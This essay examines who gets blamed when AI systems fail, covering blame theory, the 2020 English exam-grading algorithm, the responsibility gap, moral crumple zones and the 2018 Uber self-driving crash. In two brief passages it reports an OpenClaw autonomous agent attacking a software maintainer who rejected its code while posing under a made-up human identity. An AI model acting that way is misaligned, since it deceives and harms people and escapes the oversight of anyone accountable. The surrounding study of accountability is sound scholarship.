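# Who Is Blamed When AI Fails: Companies, Regulators and Levels of Government

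## What it means to blame someone for an AI failure

Banks, insurers, hospitals and welfare offices use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or a benefit. When such a system goes wrong, the companies and public bodies behind it argue over who is at fault. In 2023, for example, families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, a large American health insurer, over an algorithm named nH Predict. They allege that the company used it to deny care that doctors had approved, knowing that it had a 90% error rate and counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool only guided staff and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, treat the case as typical and list the engineers, the company, the case managers and the AI system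 as candidates for blame. One could add the federal agency that oversees Medicare, the public insurance programme these patients belonged to.

Disputes like this one raise the questions of who gets blamed and whether any party will still have enough reason to spend money on safety if blame is spread thinly over many. Both questions require some definitions, because courts and political scientists distinguish between "to blame", "responsible" and "accountable", which everyday English uses almost interchangeably.

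### The parties and the levels of government

A developer builds an AI system or the model inside it, and is also the vendor when it sells to the organization in question. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank or city, puts the system to use. An operator works with the system day to day and often has the last chance to stop a mistake. A regulator checks whether the others follow the rules. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, places obligations on both developers and deployers, and Constantino argues in *Accountable AI* that accountability depends on what people on both sides do.

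Political scientists speak of multilevel governance when local, regional, national and supranational bodies share authority over one subject. For AI, a city may buy the software, a state or region may pass its own law, a national government sets up the regulator, and EU institutions write the law that the regulator enforces. Resodihardjo (2023), in *Blame Games*, extends the term to the private partners that governments need to reach their goals, so vendors are part of the system too. She warns that accountability tends to suffer in such networks because so many actors take part (the "problem of many hands").

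The EU's AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce it. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, and the few draft plans split market surveillance (the policing of products already on sale) among several bodies. In many countries that summer, a citizen with a complaint could not have known which regulator to hold to account.

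### An invented case

An example makes the distinctions that follow easier to see. A city in an EU country buys a system that checks benefit claims for signs of fraud. Suppose the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply in full, so the vendor has to assess the system before selling it. The national regulator reads the vendor's assessment, finds nothing wrong with it and publicly approves the system. The city council had made that approval a condition of the purchase.

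Once in use, the system mixes up people who share a name and a date of birth, and it flags 300 innocent households. A caseworker has two minutes for each flag and confirms nearly all of them. The city stops the payments and sends the households letters accusing them of fraud. Four months later a local newspaper uncovers the error.

An AI failure can be a harm or a disappointment. The 300 letters are a harm, as a death or an injury would be. A disappointment injures nobody directly, but a benefit never comes or a rule costs more than people think it is worth. Residents would still want to know whose fault it was if the system had made no mistakes but had recovered only a tenth of the money the vendor promised, or if the vendor had pulled out of the sale and blamed the cost of complying with the AI Act. Research on international organisations already defines failure this broadly. The political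 scientist Tim Heinkelmann-Wild studies failures as cases in which an organisation falls short of public expectations, whether by doing something badly or by doing nothing.

Disappointments are more open to dispute than harms. Hinterleitner (2020) notes in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* that everyone can see the loss in some controversies, while in others it is less clear. A false fraud accusation is clearly bad, but whether a delayed product counts as a loss depends a good deal on who is describing it.

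### Blame as a judgement about harm and responsibility

Christopher Hood, a public administration scholar who published a book on blame in government in 2011, defines blaming as attributing something bad or wrong to a person or entity. Hinterleitner calls the two parts of this definition perceived loss and perceived responsibility. Resodihardjo, who also draws on Hood, specifies that the harm must seem avoidable.

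Blame requires both harm and responsibility. If the caseworker had noticed the mix-up before any letter went out, the city would have had a bug report but no scandal. Resodihardjo calls this "no harm, no foul". If a flood had wrecked the city's records office and the households had lost their payments that way, they would have been just as badly off but would have had nobody to accuse, at least at first. Resodihardjo notes that this "Act of God" defence has become weaker, because people who rely on government to manage risks ask after a flood why they weren't warned in time. The defence is probably even weaker for software, because a company that speaks of an unforeseeable glitch can expect to be asked who tested the product.

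In a dispute, opponents of those in power stress both halves of blame, the loss and the officials' part in it, while the officials play both down. According to Resodihardjo, a strong reputation protects an actor from blame, and a repeat of an earlier crisis increases the blame, because the actor could have learned from the first one.

Both halves are perceptions and can be wrong. In the city's case, the newspaper reports in a headline that the national regulator had approved the system. The regulator only read a file, because the Act requires the producer to assess a high-risk system before sale, but many readers will think the regulator tested it. The regulator is still blamed, and its director may lose her job.

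### Cause, duty, accountability and liability

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from the word "responsible". *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate four senses: being a cause of something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible.

Being a cause is the weakest of these. Porter and colleagues count an actor as a cause if its conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. By that test, the causes in the city's case include the vendor's faulty matching, the regulator's approval, the city's decision to stop payments on a single confirmation, the caseworker's click and the software itself. People use "blame" in this sense when they say, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia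 of Philosophy, that Hurricane Hugo is to blame for the destruction of Charleston's harbour. Philosophers mostly set this usage aside because it makes no sense to forgive a hurricane.

Separating cause from blame matters in practice because investigators have to be able to trace causes without accusing anyone. NHS England, which runs the English health service, advises people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" entirely because it so strongly suggests blame and liability. Porter and colleagues separate the two by arguing that causing a harm is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but never sufficient for either.

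A duty comes with a role and exists before anything has gone wrong. The vendor has to assess its product, the city has to organise human oversight, and the caseworker has to check the flags. Porter and colleagues add that a reasonable duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The caseworker's duty is clear but not achievable, because nobody can resolve a mistaken identity in two minutes.

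Moral responsibility is the kind of responsibility closest to blame. Porter and colleagues attribute an outcome to an actor if the actor was a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. The actor deserves resentment, or a demand for an apology, if it also fell short of a moral duty or an ordinary standard of care. On this account, the caseworker is a poor target for blame, but the vendor is a good one if its engineers could have foreseen that some people share a name and a birthday. The software cannot deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. These are conditions for deserving blame, whereas public blame is whatever people conclude from the evidence that reaches them.

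Porter and colleagues call that last condition "moral accountability", which is a little unfortunate, because political scientists use "accountability" for something more institutional. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual definition, which comes from Mark Bovens, to AI. Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the invented case, the city's head of benefits answers to the council and the regulator's director to a parliamentary committee. Either might explain herself so well that the forum clears her, which is accountability without blame. There can also be blame without accountability, as when a councillor denounces Brussels but the council has no power to summon anyone from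 the European Commission to reply.

Sometimes nobody can be found to explain an AI failure. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues discuss an incident with OpenClaw, open-source software for running autonomous AI agents, in which an agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it. The researchers argue that better standards or audits cannot produce accountability in such arrangements unless the arrangements themselves change. Their evidence is qualitative (15 papers, 27 expert interviews and public documents on OpenClaw), so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

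Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. In common-law countries such as Ireland and the United States, the main basis for liability is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Other forms of liability do not depend on the defendant's own carelessness. An employer can be liable for the wrongs of its employees (vicarious liability), and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful (strict product liability). A company that breaks a contract is liable to the other party, but seldom to anyone else.

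A court might therefore find the city negligent for giving caseworkers two minutes per file and order it to compensate the households. The city could then recover the money from the vendor, whose contract had promised a maximum rate of false matches. The court might dismiss the claim against the regulator on the ground that it owed no duty of care to individual claimants. Newspapers would still blame the regulator, but the vendor would pay all the compensation, and most residents would never learn its name.

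Ordinary people also separate blame from liability. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented incidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data, and divided the legal fault in percentages among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI system itself. Although the participants had just been trained in legal tests of fault, such as whether a party had shown a lack of care, 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system, which under American law cannot be a defendant or pay anyone. The experimenters then explained that the system is not a legal person and asked for a new division. In between 27% and 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, part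 of that blame moved to the victim or the user. The participants took part online and never deliberated together, so the percentages may not carry over to real juries. The shift itself is the more interesting finding, because a victim's share of the fault can reduce their compensation or, under some states' rules, eliminate it.

Killoran and Park say people blame AI systems, which cannot be responsible, because modern systems are opaque and seem to have human-like agency. They propose treating such blame as a clue to what went wrong, not simply as a mistake. In the city's case, a claimant who complains that "the computer just decided" points to a missing explanation, and a caseworker who protests that the system left no time to disagree points to a loss of human control. The paper is an opinion piece that proposes a classification, and it leaves linking such complaints to legal outcomes to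 later research.

### How far research has covered AI and levels of government

Experts surveyed about AI risks hold both companies and governments responsible for addressing them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated the responsibility of different actors for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. On nearly every risk, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was between "highly" and "primarily" responsible. Ratings for "governance actors" were similarly high in most risk categories. The experts were judging duties in advance, not assigning blame after a failure. The survey also put governments, regulators and standards bodies into one group, so the ratings don't show how much the experts expect of a city compared with the European Commission.

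Studies that separate the levels of government have examined subjects other than AI failures. *Multilevel blame games* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl, 2019) examines whom politicians blamed for EU policies on border control, asylum and welfare entitlements. *Who Is to Blame (or Praise)?* reports a survey experiment on public services with 5,000 Italians, many of whom attributed responsibility to the wrong level of government, especially where the responsibilities of local, regional and central government overlap. Searches of preprint archives and the web found no study that measures how the public divides blame for an AI failure among levels of government.

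Findings from these fields may still apply to AI, but blame over asylum or border control passes mainly between public bodies. An AI failure usually also involves a private company that built the system, and every level of government can blame that company.

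## How officials and companies avoid blame

In the invented case, the city council agreed to buy the fraud-checking system only if the national regulator approved it first. This condition may have been simple caution, but it also gave the council someone to blame if the system went wrong. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how officials avoid blame, mostly in fields like welfare, health and schools. Their ideas were not developed for AI, so applying them to it is an extension.

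### Why politicians fear blame more than they want credit

Politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, traced this preference to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. Suppose a city changes its rules so that 300 households get €100 more a month and another 300 get €100 less. The sums cancel out, but the losers are more likely to remember the change when they vote, so a mayor seeking re-election may leave the rules alone. An AI system can create the same imbalance. If the fraud checker had cleared thousands of honest claims a week sooner, few residents would have noticed, but its 300 false accusations made the newspaper.

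Weaver listed eight ways in which politicians avoid blame. They keep painful questions off the agenda, redefine an issue so that the losses are harder to see, or spend money to spare the people who would lose. They leave unpopular decisions to others, find a scapegoat, or switch to the popular side. They act together with rivals so that nobody stands out, or give up their own discretion in advance.

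Politicians avoid blame by passing the buck before a failure, which means handing an awkward decision to somebody else, and by looking for a scapegoat afterwards. For example, a minister passes the buck by leaving a regulator to decide how accurate a medical AI system must be. If the system then misses a string of tumours and the minister sacks the regulator's director, the director becomes a scapegoat.

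Officials can also avoid blame by giving up discretion, though they then lose chances to look good. A parliament that links pensions to prices by law can no longer claim credit for raising them, but it avoids the yearly fight over the amount. Similarly, a caseworker who must follow an algorithm's score gets no thanks for spotting an honest claimant whom the software flagged, but nobody can accuse her of letting a fraudster through.

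### Presentation, agency and policy

Christopher Hood groups ways of avoiding blame into three types. Presentational strategies change how people see a failure, agency strategies limit an official's formal responsibility for it, and policy strategies rely on rules that remove discretion or attract little criticism (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007, *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*).

Presentation covers spin, excuses and justifications. The city's press office might call the 300 letters a "data-matching glitch" that affected fewer than 1% of claimants. Resodihardjo cites research arguing that people tend to blame operational staff when they see a failure as a one-off, and ministers and other leaders when they see it as a sign of a wider problem. Calling the failure a glitch would therefore tend to shift blame from the mayor to the caseworker and the vendor's engineers.

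Buying a system from a vendor can work as an agency strategy. A city can say that the vendor built and tested the software, while the vendor's contract may say that the software only supports decisions that city staff make. After a failure, each can produce a document that assigns the decision to the other. UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict similarly separates the tool from the staff who used it.

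Following an algorithm's score belongs to the policy family. If the city's rules stop a payment whenever the score passes 80 and a caseworker confirms the flag, no official ever chose to stop a particular family's money. Civil servants have long defended themselves by pointing to the rule book, and an algorithm is a rule book that applies itself. (Whether the public accepts the excuse when the rule is an algorithm is something that researchers have tested in experiments.)

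Agency and policy strategies have to be in place before a failure, and once the failure becomes public, officials have little left except presentation. With AI, much of the blame avoidance therefore happens during procurement and contract drafting, where it is hard to distinguish from ordinary prudence. A clause that requires human review may be meant to improve safety, to deflect blame, or both. The time and authority the reviewer gets are better evidence of its purpose than the clause itself.

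Weaver's reasoning depends on voters, whom companies do not have. But a company can lose customers and investors in a scandal, so it has a comparable motive to avoid blame. It also has a reason to apologise more slowly than a minister would, because an admission of fault may be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

### How well these strategies work

Hood and colleagues also tested what happens once officials are under attack. They expected officials to deny the problem first, then admit the problem but deny responsibility, and admit both only as a last resort. They studied two school exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, about 16,700 candidates had missing or wrong results. In England in 2002, exam boards had shifted the grade boundaries, and 1,945 candidates received better overall grades after re-grading. For each case, the researchers rated how much blame appeared in about 100 days of coverage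 in six newspapers. They then used a statistical model to check whether a minister's response on one day was followed by more or less blame the next, allowing for the usual rise and fall of a news story.

Ministers' retreat was messier than expected. They took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility, but they had announced inquiries almost at once, before denying anything. Seven of the twelve ministerial responses in England made a measurable difference to the next day's blame, while none in Scotland did. Blame rose after two instant rebuttals and fell after the other five responses, four of which included a promise to put things right. In three of those four, the education secretary, Estelle Morris, was still denying fault. Her eventual resignation had no measurable effect on the next day's coverage.

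Delegation protected ministers less than the theory implies. England had several exam boards and a separate regulator above them, so Morris had several bodies she could blame. She sacked the regulator's head on day 45, he attacked her in public, and she resigned on day 71. Scotland had a single exam authority, whose chief executive resigned on the third day. No Scottish minister resigned, although the education minister later moved to another post. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and Hood and colleagues suggest that the ministers' personalities may explain some of the difference.

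In 2002, most of the trouble lay with one English exam board, OCR. It was not formally a public body, so Morris had no legal power to dismiss its head, who kept his job and never accepted personal responsibility. A mayor would have the same difficulty with the chief executive of a company that sells AI software.

### The exam grades of 2020

In March 2020 Gavin Williamson, then England's education secretary, cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Universities rely on A-levels, the exams that most applicants take at 18, so students still needed grades. Williamson directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to base grades on teachers' assessments and to adjust them so that they did not rise much above the previous year's. The other three nations of the United Kingdom planned similar adjustments.

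In England, teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual used the rankings but largely ignored the predicted grades. It took the school's recent results in the subject and adjusted them for the new class's earlier exam results. Suppose 20% of a school's past chemistry students earned an A or better. National data suggest that 15% of students with their earlier exam results would normally do so, compared with 18% of students with the new class's earlier results. The school's new share is 20 + (18 − 15) = 23%. In a class of 100, only the top 23 students in the teachers' ranking get an A or better, whatever grades the teachers predicted.

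This was a statistical rule, not machine learning. People designed it, tested 11 or 12 versions and could have worked through any one result by hand. Blame would be harder to assign for a machine-learning system, because its makers often cannot explain an individual result.

The rule had known flaws. Small classes gave too little data, so their teachers' more generous predictions counted for more, which helped private schools. In a worked example in the statistics magazine *Significance*, students at a strong school normally finished a full grade above what their earlier results predicted, but Ofqual's method gave the new class an advantage of only 0.65 of a grade. Duong, in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, reports that in testing, the best version disagreed with real exam grades about 35% of the time in A-level biology and half the time in French. Exam grades are not perfectly reliable either.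 Ofqual estimated that a 2018 economics grade had a 74% chance of being correct.

Scotland published its results first and dropped its grade adjustment on 11 August, after complaints that it had penalised students in poorer areas. England published its A-level results two days later. Ofqual had lowered 39% of the grades teachers predicted, according to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, and teenagers gathered in Westminster to chant obscenities about the algorithm. Wales, Northern Ireland and England also switched to teachers' grades on 17 August, and England was the last to announce the change.

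### What ministers and the regulator said of each other

Prime Minister Boris Johnson at first defended England's exam results as "robust" and "dependable for employers" (The Week, *Exam U-turn*). On 26 August, nine days after the reversal, he blamed a "mutant algorithm". Williamson told the House of Commons on 1 September that the "independent regulator Ofqual" had put the system in place (Williamson, 2020, *2020 Statement on the Education System*).

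Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, answered the next day in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*. He apologised and wrote that the decision to adjust teachers' grades with statistics was the minister's, while the implementation was entirely Ofqual's. He added that Ofqual could have refused the minister's direction but had chosen not to, and that "the blame lies with us collectively". Robert Halfon, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, summarised the statement as "Not me, guv".

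The two sides disagreed even about how exams came to be cancelled. Taylor said that Ofqual's first choice had been to hold exams with students spaced apart and that Williamson had cancelled them without consulting it further, according to the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 2 September. Williamson told the same MPs that he had met Ofqual the day before the cancellation and that its chief regulator, Sally Collier, had agreed that a normal exam season was not viable, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 16 September.

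Williamson and Taylor gave different accounts of the weekend before the reversal. After Scotland's change of course, Williamson had promised that students in England could appeal using a mock exam result, although Ofqual had warned him that it could not be sure such grades would be trustworthy. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual agreed the rules for these appeals with Williamson's office and published them at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. That evening Williamson telephoned Collier and then Taylor to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock, and the rules came off the website. By Sunday evening Ofqual had decided that using teachers' grades was the only orderly solution. Williamson denied asking Ofqual to remove the rules and said he had wanted to make them more generous.

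Asked to define his legal relationship with Ofqual, Williamson said he could issue it a direction, but it only had to take the direction into account. He told the MPs that Ofqual was technically more answerable to them than to him. Taylor described less freedom, saying Ofqual could refuse a policy only if it contradicted Ofqual's legal duties.

Collier resigned on 25 August. Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, also lost his post that week. Williamson stayed until a reshuffle in September 2021.

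### Which strategies worked in 2020

Ofqual's independence probably helped Williamson keep his job, because he could describe its decisions as its own. Two officials left. But that independence also allowed the regulator to contradict him in public. Taylor had dates, times and written records, much as the regulator sacked in 2002 had. Once MPs had heard about the Saturday telephone calls, it was hard to present Williamson as a bystander. FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco* reports that Kate Green, Labour's education spokesperson, said he had repeatedly tried to blame Ofqual and officials and that it was now clear he was responsible.

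The formula gave officials the least protection, although in theory a fixed rule spares them because nobody has singled out any particular student. Taylor explained why to MPs with the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them do badly on the day and get a B. In 2020, Ofqual picked the 200 with a ranking and a formula, while all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. In Weaver's terms, each downgraded student could see a loss against the teacher's prediction that an exam would have hidden. Secrecy made this worse. Robert Halfon notes on his website that his committee asked Ofqual in July to publish the method at once so that outsiders could examine it, but Ofqual did not do so until results day.

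A benefits agency or a bank that follows an algorithm's score may not face the same reaction. Students knew or could soon learn what their teachers had predicted, and hundreds of thousands received their results on the same morning. Someone turned down by a bank's algorithm usually has no second opinion to compare with the score and does not know who else it turned down.

Presentation did little for the government at first, and Johnson's praise of the results lasted only days. The effect of his "mutant algorithm" remark is harder to judge without a day-by-day count like the one for 2002. The remark was misleading, because "mutant" suggests that the formula had changed by itself, whereas Taylor wrote that it failed even while "operating exactly as we had intended it to". It did shift attention from the people who had chosen the formula to the formula itself.

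Williamson also defended himself by pointing out that others had made the same choice. He told the committee that every major party and all four nations had chosen the same approach, and that 89% of those who answered a consultation of more than 12,700 people had supported it. Halfon interrupted him with "We get all that". The argument was partly fair, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had made the same mistake, but Scotland's reversal had given England two days' warning before England's results came out.

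Replacing the grades did more than any other response to meet the complaint, but it did not end the argument over who was at fault. This fits the finding from 2002 that promises of a remedy calmed the press more than denials. The order of events also differs from the staged retreat, because Williamson apologised on 17 August, when he announced the new grades, and ministers went back to blaming the algorithm and Ofqual in the following weeks.

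### How political institutions shape the outcome

Williamson's tactics alone do not explain his survival. *Policy Controversies and Political Blame Games* (Hinterleitner, 2020) compares fifteen blame games in the United Kingdom, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, including those over Berlin's delayed airport and a Swiss corporate tax reform. Hinterleitner argues that a country's institutions strongly influence how a blame game ends. They shape how government and opposition confront each other, when ministers are customarily expected to resign, and how directly the government runs the policy. The type of issue also matters, because people care more about some controversies than others and feel closer to them.

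In the British cases, these conditions favoured ministers. Custom rarely requires a minister to resign without personal fault, and frequent reshuffles move ministers out of posts where they would face blame. Governments have also given much of their work to agencies, so the press and parliamentary committees look mainly at administrative mistakes. One of Hinterleitner's cases is Stafford Hospital in England, where patients suffered appalling care between 2005 and 2009, partly because managers were chasing performance targets. After an inquiry reported in 2013, campaigners and many MPs demanded that the head of the National Health Service resign. He stayed, no minister lost office, and the government left the system of targets largely in place.

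The exam case fits this pattern only in part. Williamson kept his job, as Hinterleitner's account would suggest, but senior officials lost theirs, and the committee questioned him closely about his own decisions. Morris's resignation in 2002 fits even less well. Even so, the comparison gives reason not to assume that any tactic works everywhere. A government that leaves AI oversight to a separate regulator has created one of the conditions that protected British ministers, but the same arrangement might protect ministers much less in a country where custom expects them to answer for their agencies.

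Hinterleitner also found that protection of this kind encourages governments to wait out a controversy instead of fixing the policy that caused it. In 2020 the government dropped the policy within days but kept the minister. It could switch quickly and easily because it already had teachers' grades to use, whereas changing the hospital targets was slower and harder. When the pandemic stopped exams again in 2021, Williamson said he would trust teachers rather than algorithms.

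## How blame is divided among developers, deployers and operators

One regulator wrote England's exam formula on one minister's direction, and the two sides still disagreed about who had decided what. Most AI systems involve more people. One company may train a model, another may build a product on it, a hospital or city may buy the product, and an employee may use it all day. When such a system fails, it can be hard to identify who was at fault, which researchers call the problem of many hands. Nobody may have had enough control over the system to deserve blame (a responsibility gap), or the public may blame someone who had very little control (a moral crumple zone).

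### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He criticised two common responses. Hierarchical responsibility makes the person at the top answer for everything, even things she could not have known. Collective responsibility makes the whole organisation answer, so a clerk who posted a letter is as guilty as the manager who ordered it. Thompson preferred to judge each official personally, by asking whether her conduct helped cause the outcome and whether she acted by choice.

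Two situations can look like many hands from the outside. Sometimes people's actions combine to cause a harm that none of them is responsible for. More often, several people are each responsible for a different part of it. In the invented city, for example, the vendor, the city's managers and the regulator each made a different mistake. A journalist who asks who accused the 300 households will get several partial answers, and everyone who gives one can truthfully point to the others. An investigator with good records can work out who was responsible for what in a case like this, but can't find a culprit in the first situation because nobody was at fault.

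The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) have since reconsidered for machine learning. Developers can dismiss errors as "bugs" that no software can avoid. People can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, as Boris Johnson did when he blamed a "mutant algorithm". Companies can own and profit from software without being liable for the harm it does. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the key individuals' responsibility was hard to see.

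### The responsibility gap

Under many hands, somebody may well deserve blame, even if finding that person takes work. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim about machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some of their actions nobody can justly be responsible at all. The argument has seven steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
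2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so she answers for the results of normal use. If the machine does something else, its manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. If it uses a neural network, they cannot read what it has learned from its insides either.
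4. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so careful engineering cannot remove them all.
5. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it has more information than they do, works too fast, or serves places that have no human expert.
6. Therefore, when such a machine causes harm, there are cases in which nobody had enough control to be responsible.
7. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so these cases will become more common.

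Matthias illustrates this with a lift system in an office tower that learns where people are waiting. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the system has adjusted itself to the building's traffic since it was installed. The building's managers never told it to skip that floor.

The usual reply is that people still chose to design, buy and use the system. A 2021 editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine applied this reply to the 2020 exam grades, arguing that people had specified the algorithm and that blaming it let them keep their jobs. That was an easy case, because Ofqual's formula was fixed and did what its designers intended. For the reply to work for a learning system, the blame has to fall on the earlier decision to expose others to that kind of mistake, rather than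 on the particular mistake. Similarly, dog owners cannot predict when a dog will bite, but they are at fault if they let one that has bitten before run loose.

Matthias anticipated this reply. He grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning of the dangers, but he calls that a separate point and adds that no safe alternative may have existed. In most public disputes, that separate point is enough to assign blame. The 300 households want to know who decided to stop payments based on the output of a system that mixes people up, and they don't much care whether anyone could have predicted the mistake in their own file.

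Step 7 is also weaker than it looks. Planetary rovers may need to learn on their own, but a city can check benefit claims by hand or pay for staff to spend more time on each flagged claim. Step 3 applies less directly to the many AI products whose models stop learning before release. Nobody can predict every output of such a model, but its developer can measure how often it fails.

The responsibility gap is more plausible when the type of failure was unexpected. The OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer may be an example, although the obvious difficulty there was that nobody could identify the person running it. Matthias also accepts that, for ordinary reasons, sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, society absorbs the loss. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common in everyday life, and the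 same possibility has since come up in law.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can absorb blame for machines, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold an operator responsible for the behaviour of an automated system over which the operator had limited control. The operator suffers the moral and legal damage, while the technology's reputation is protected. This may happen by accident or by design. Elish distinguishes it from ordinary scapegoating because the way the system is arranged pushes blame towards the operator.

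American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Regulators also certify the autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research has found that pilots are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of monitoring, and that their flying skills fade when the software does most of the flying. If a crash happens during a handover that gave the pilot the specified time, the autopilot has met its standard, so the blame falls on the pilot.

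Air France Flight 447 crashed in this way in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic a few minutes later. French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the aircraft gave its crew, but American news outlets led with the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. The pilots did make a fatal error, so "limited control" does not mean that the operator did nothing wrong.

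Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 overdosed patients, its display indicated that it had delivered no radiation, so the technician had no way to notice the fault. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators most easily become crumple zones just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has studied the causes, and when they could see that something was wrong. She chose her cases to explain the idea, so they cannot show how often this happens.

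In the invented city, the caseworker who confirmed the false flags is most likely to be the crumple zone. The newspaper can name her, her click is on record, and under the city's rules, a person made the decision. Holding her responsible would also end the search for the engineers and managers who contributed to the errors. This case has no responsibility gap, because the vendor could have foreseen the mix-ups.

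### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the fullest account of the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

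The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, even though a slower impact might have been less harmful. It relied on the driver, Vasquez, to act, and WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019) notes that Uber had not designed it to alert her. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

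The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said that she had spent 34% of the trip looking at the phone, on a route she had already driven 73 times without trouble.

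The agency listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Its investigators described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber did too little to counter it. The company had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests, without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber cut the crew from two people to one, while its competitor Cruise used two.

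The Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight also contributed to the crash. The state required developers to submit a short written statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had a driver, so it submitted nothing. Vasquez's presence therefore exempted Uber from the requirement, and she was also the company's main protection against a software failure. After the crash, Arizona stopped Uber's tests but let other companies continue under the same rules, which had not changed when the NTSB finished its report 20 months later.

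The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had issued only voluntary guidance. It invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety, which NHTSA did not evaluate. Only 16 had done so by late 2019, whereas 62 held permits to test in California. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because none required a car to have it. By tradition, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car that drives itself while a person watches does not fit clearly into either category, and the NTSB asked both levels of government to act.

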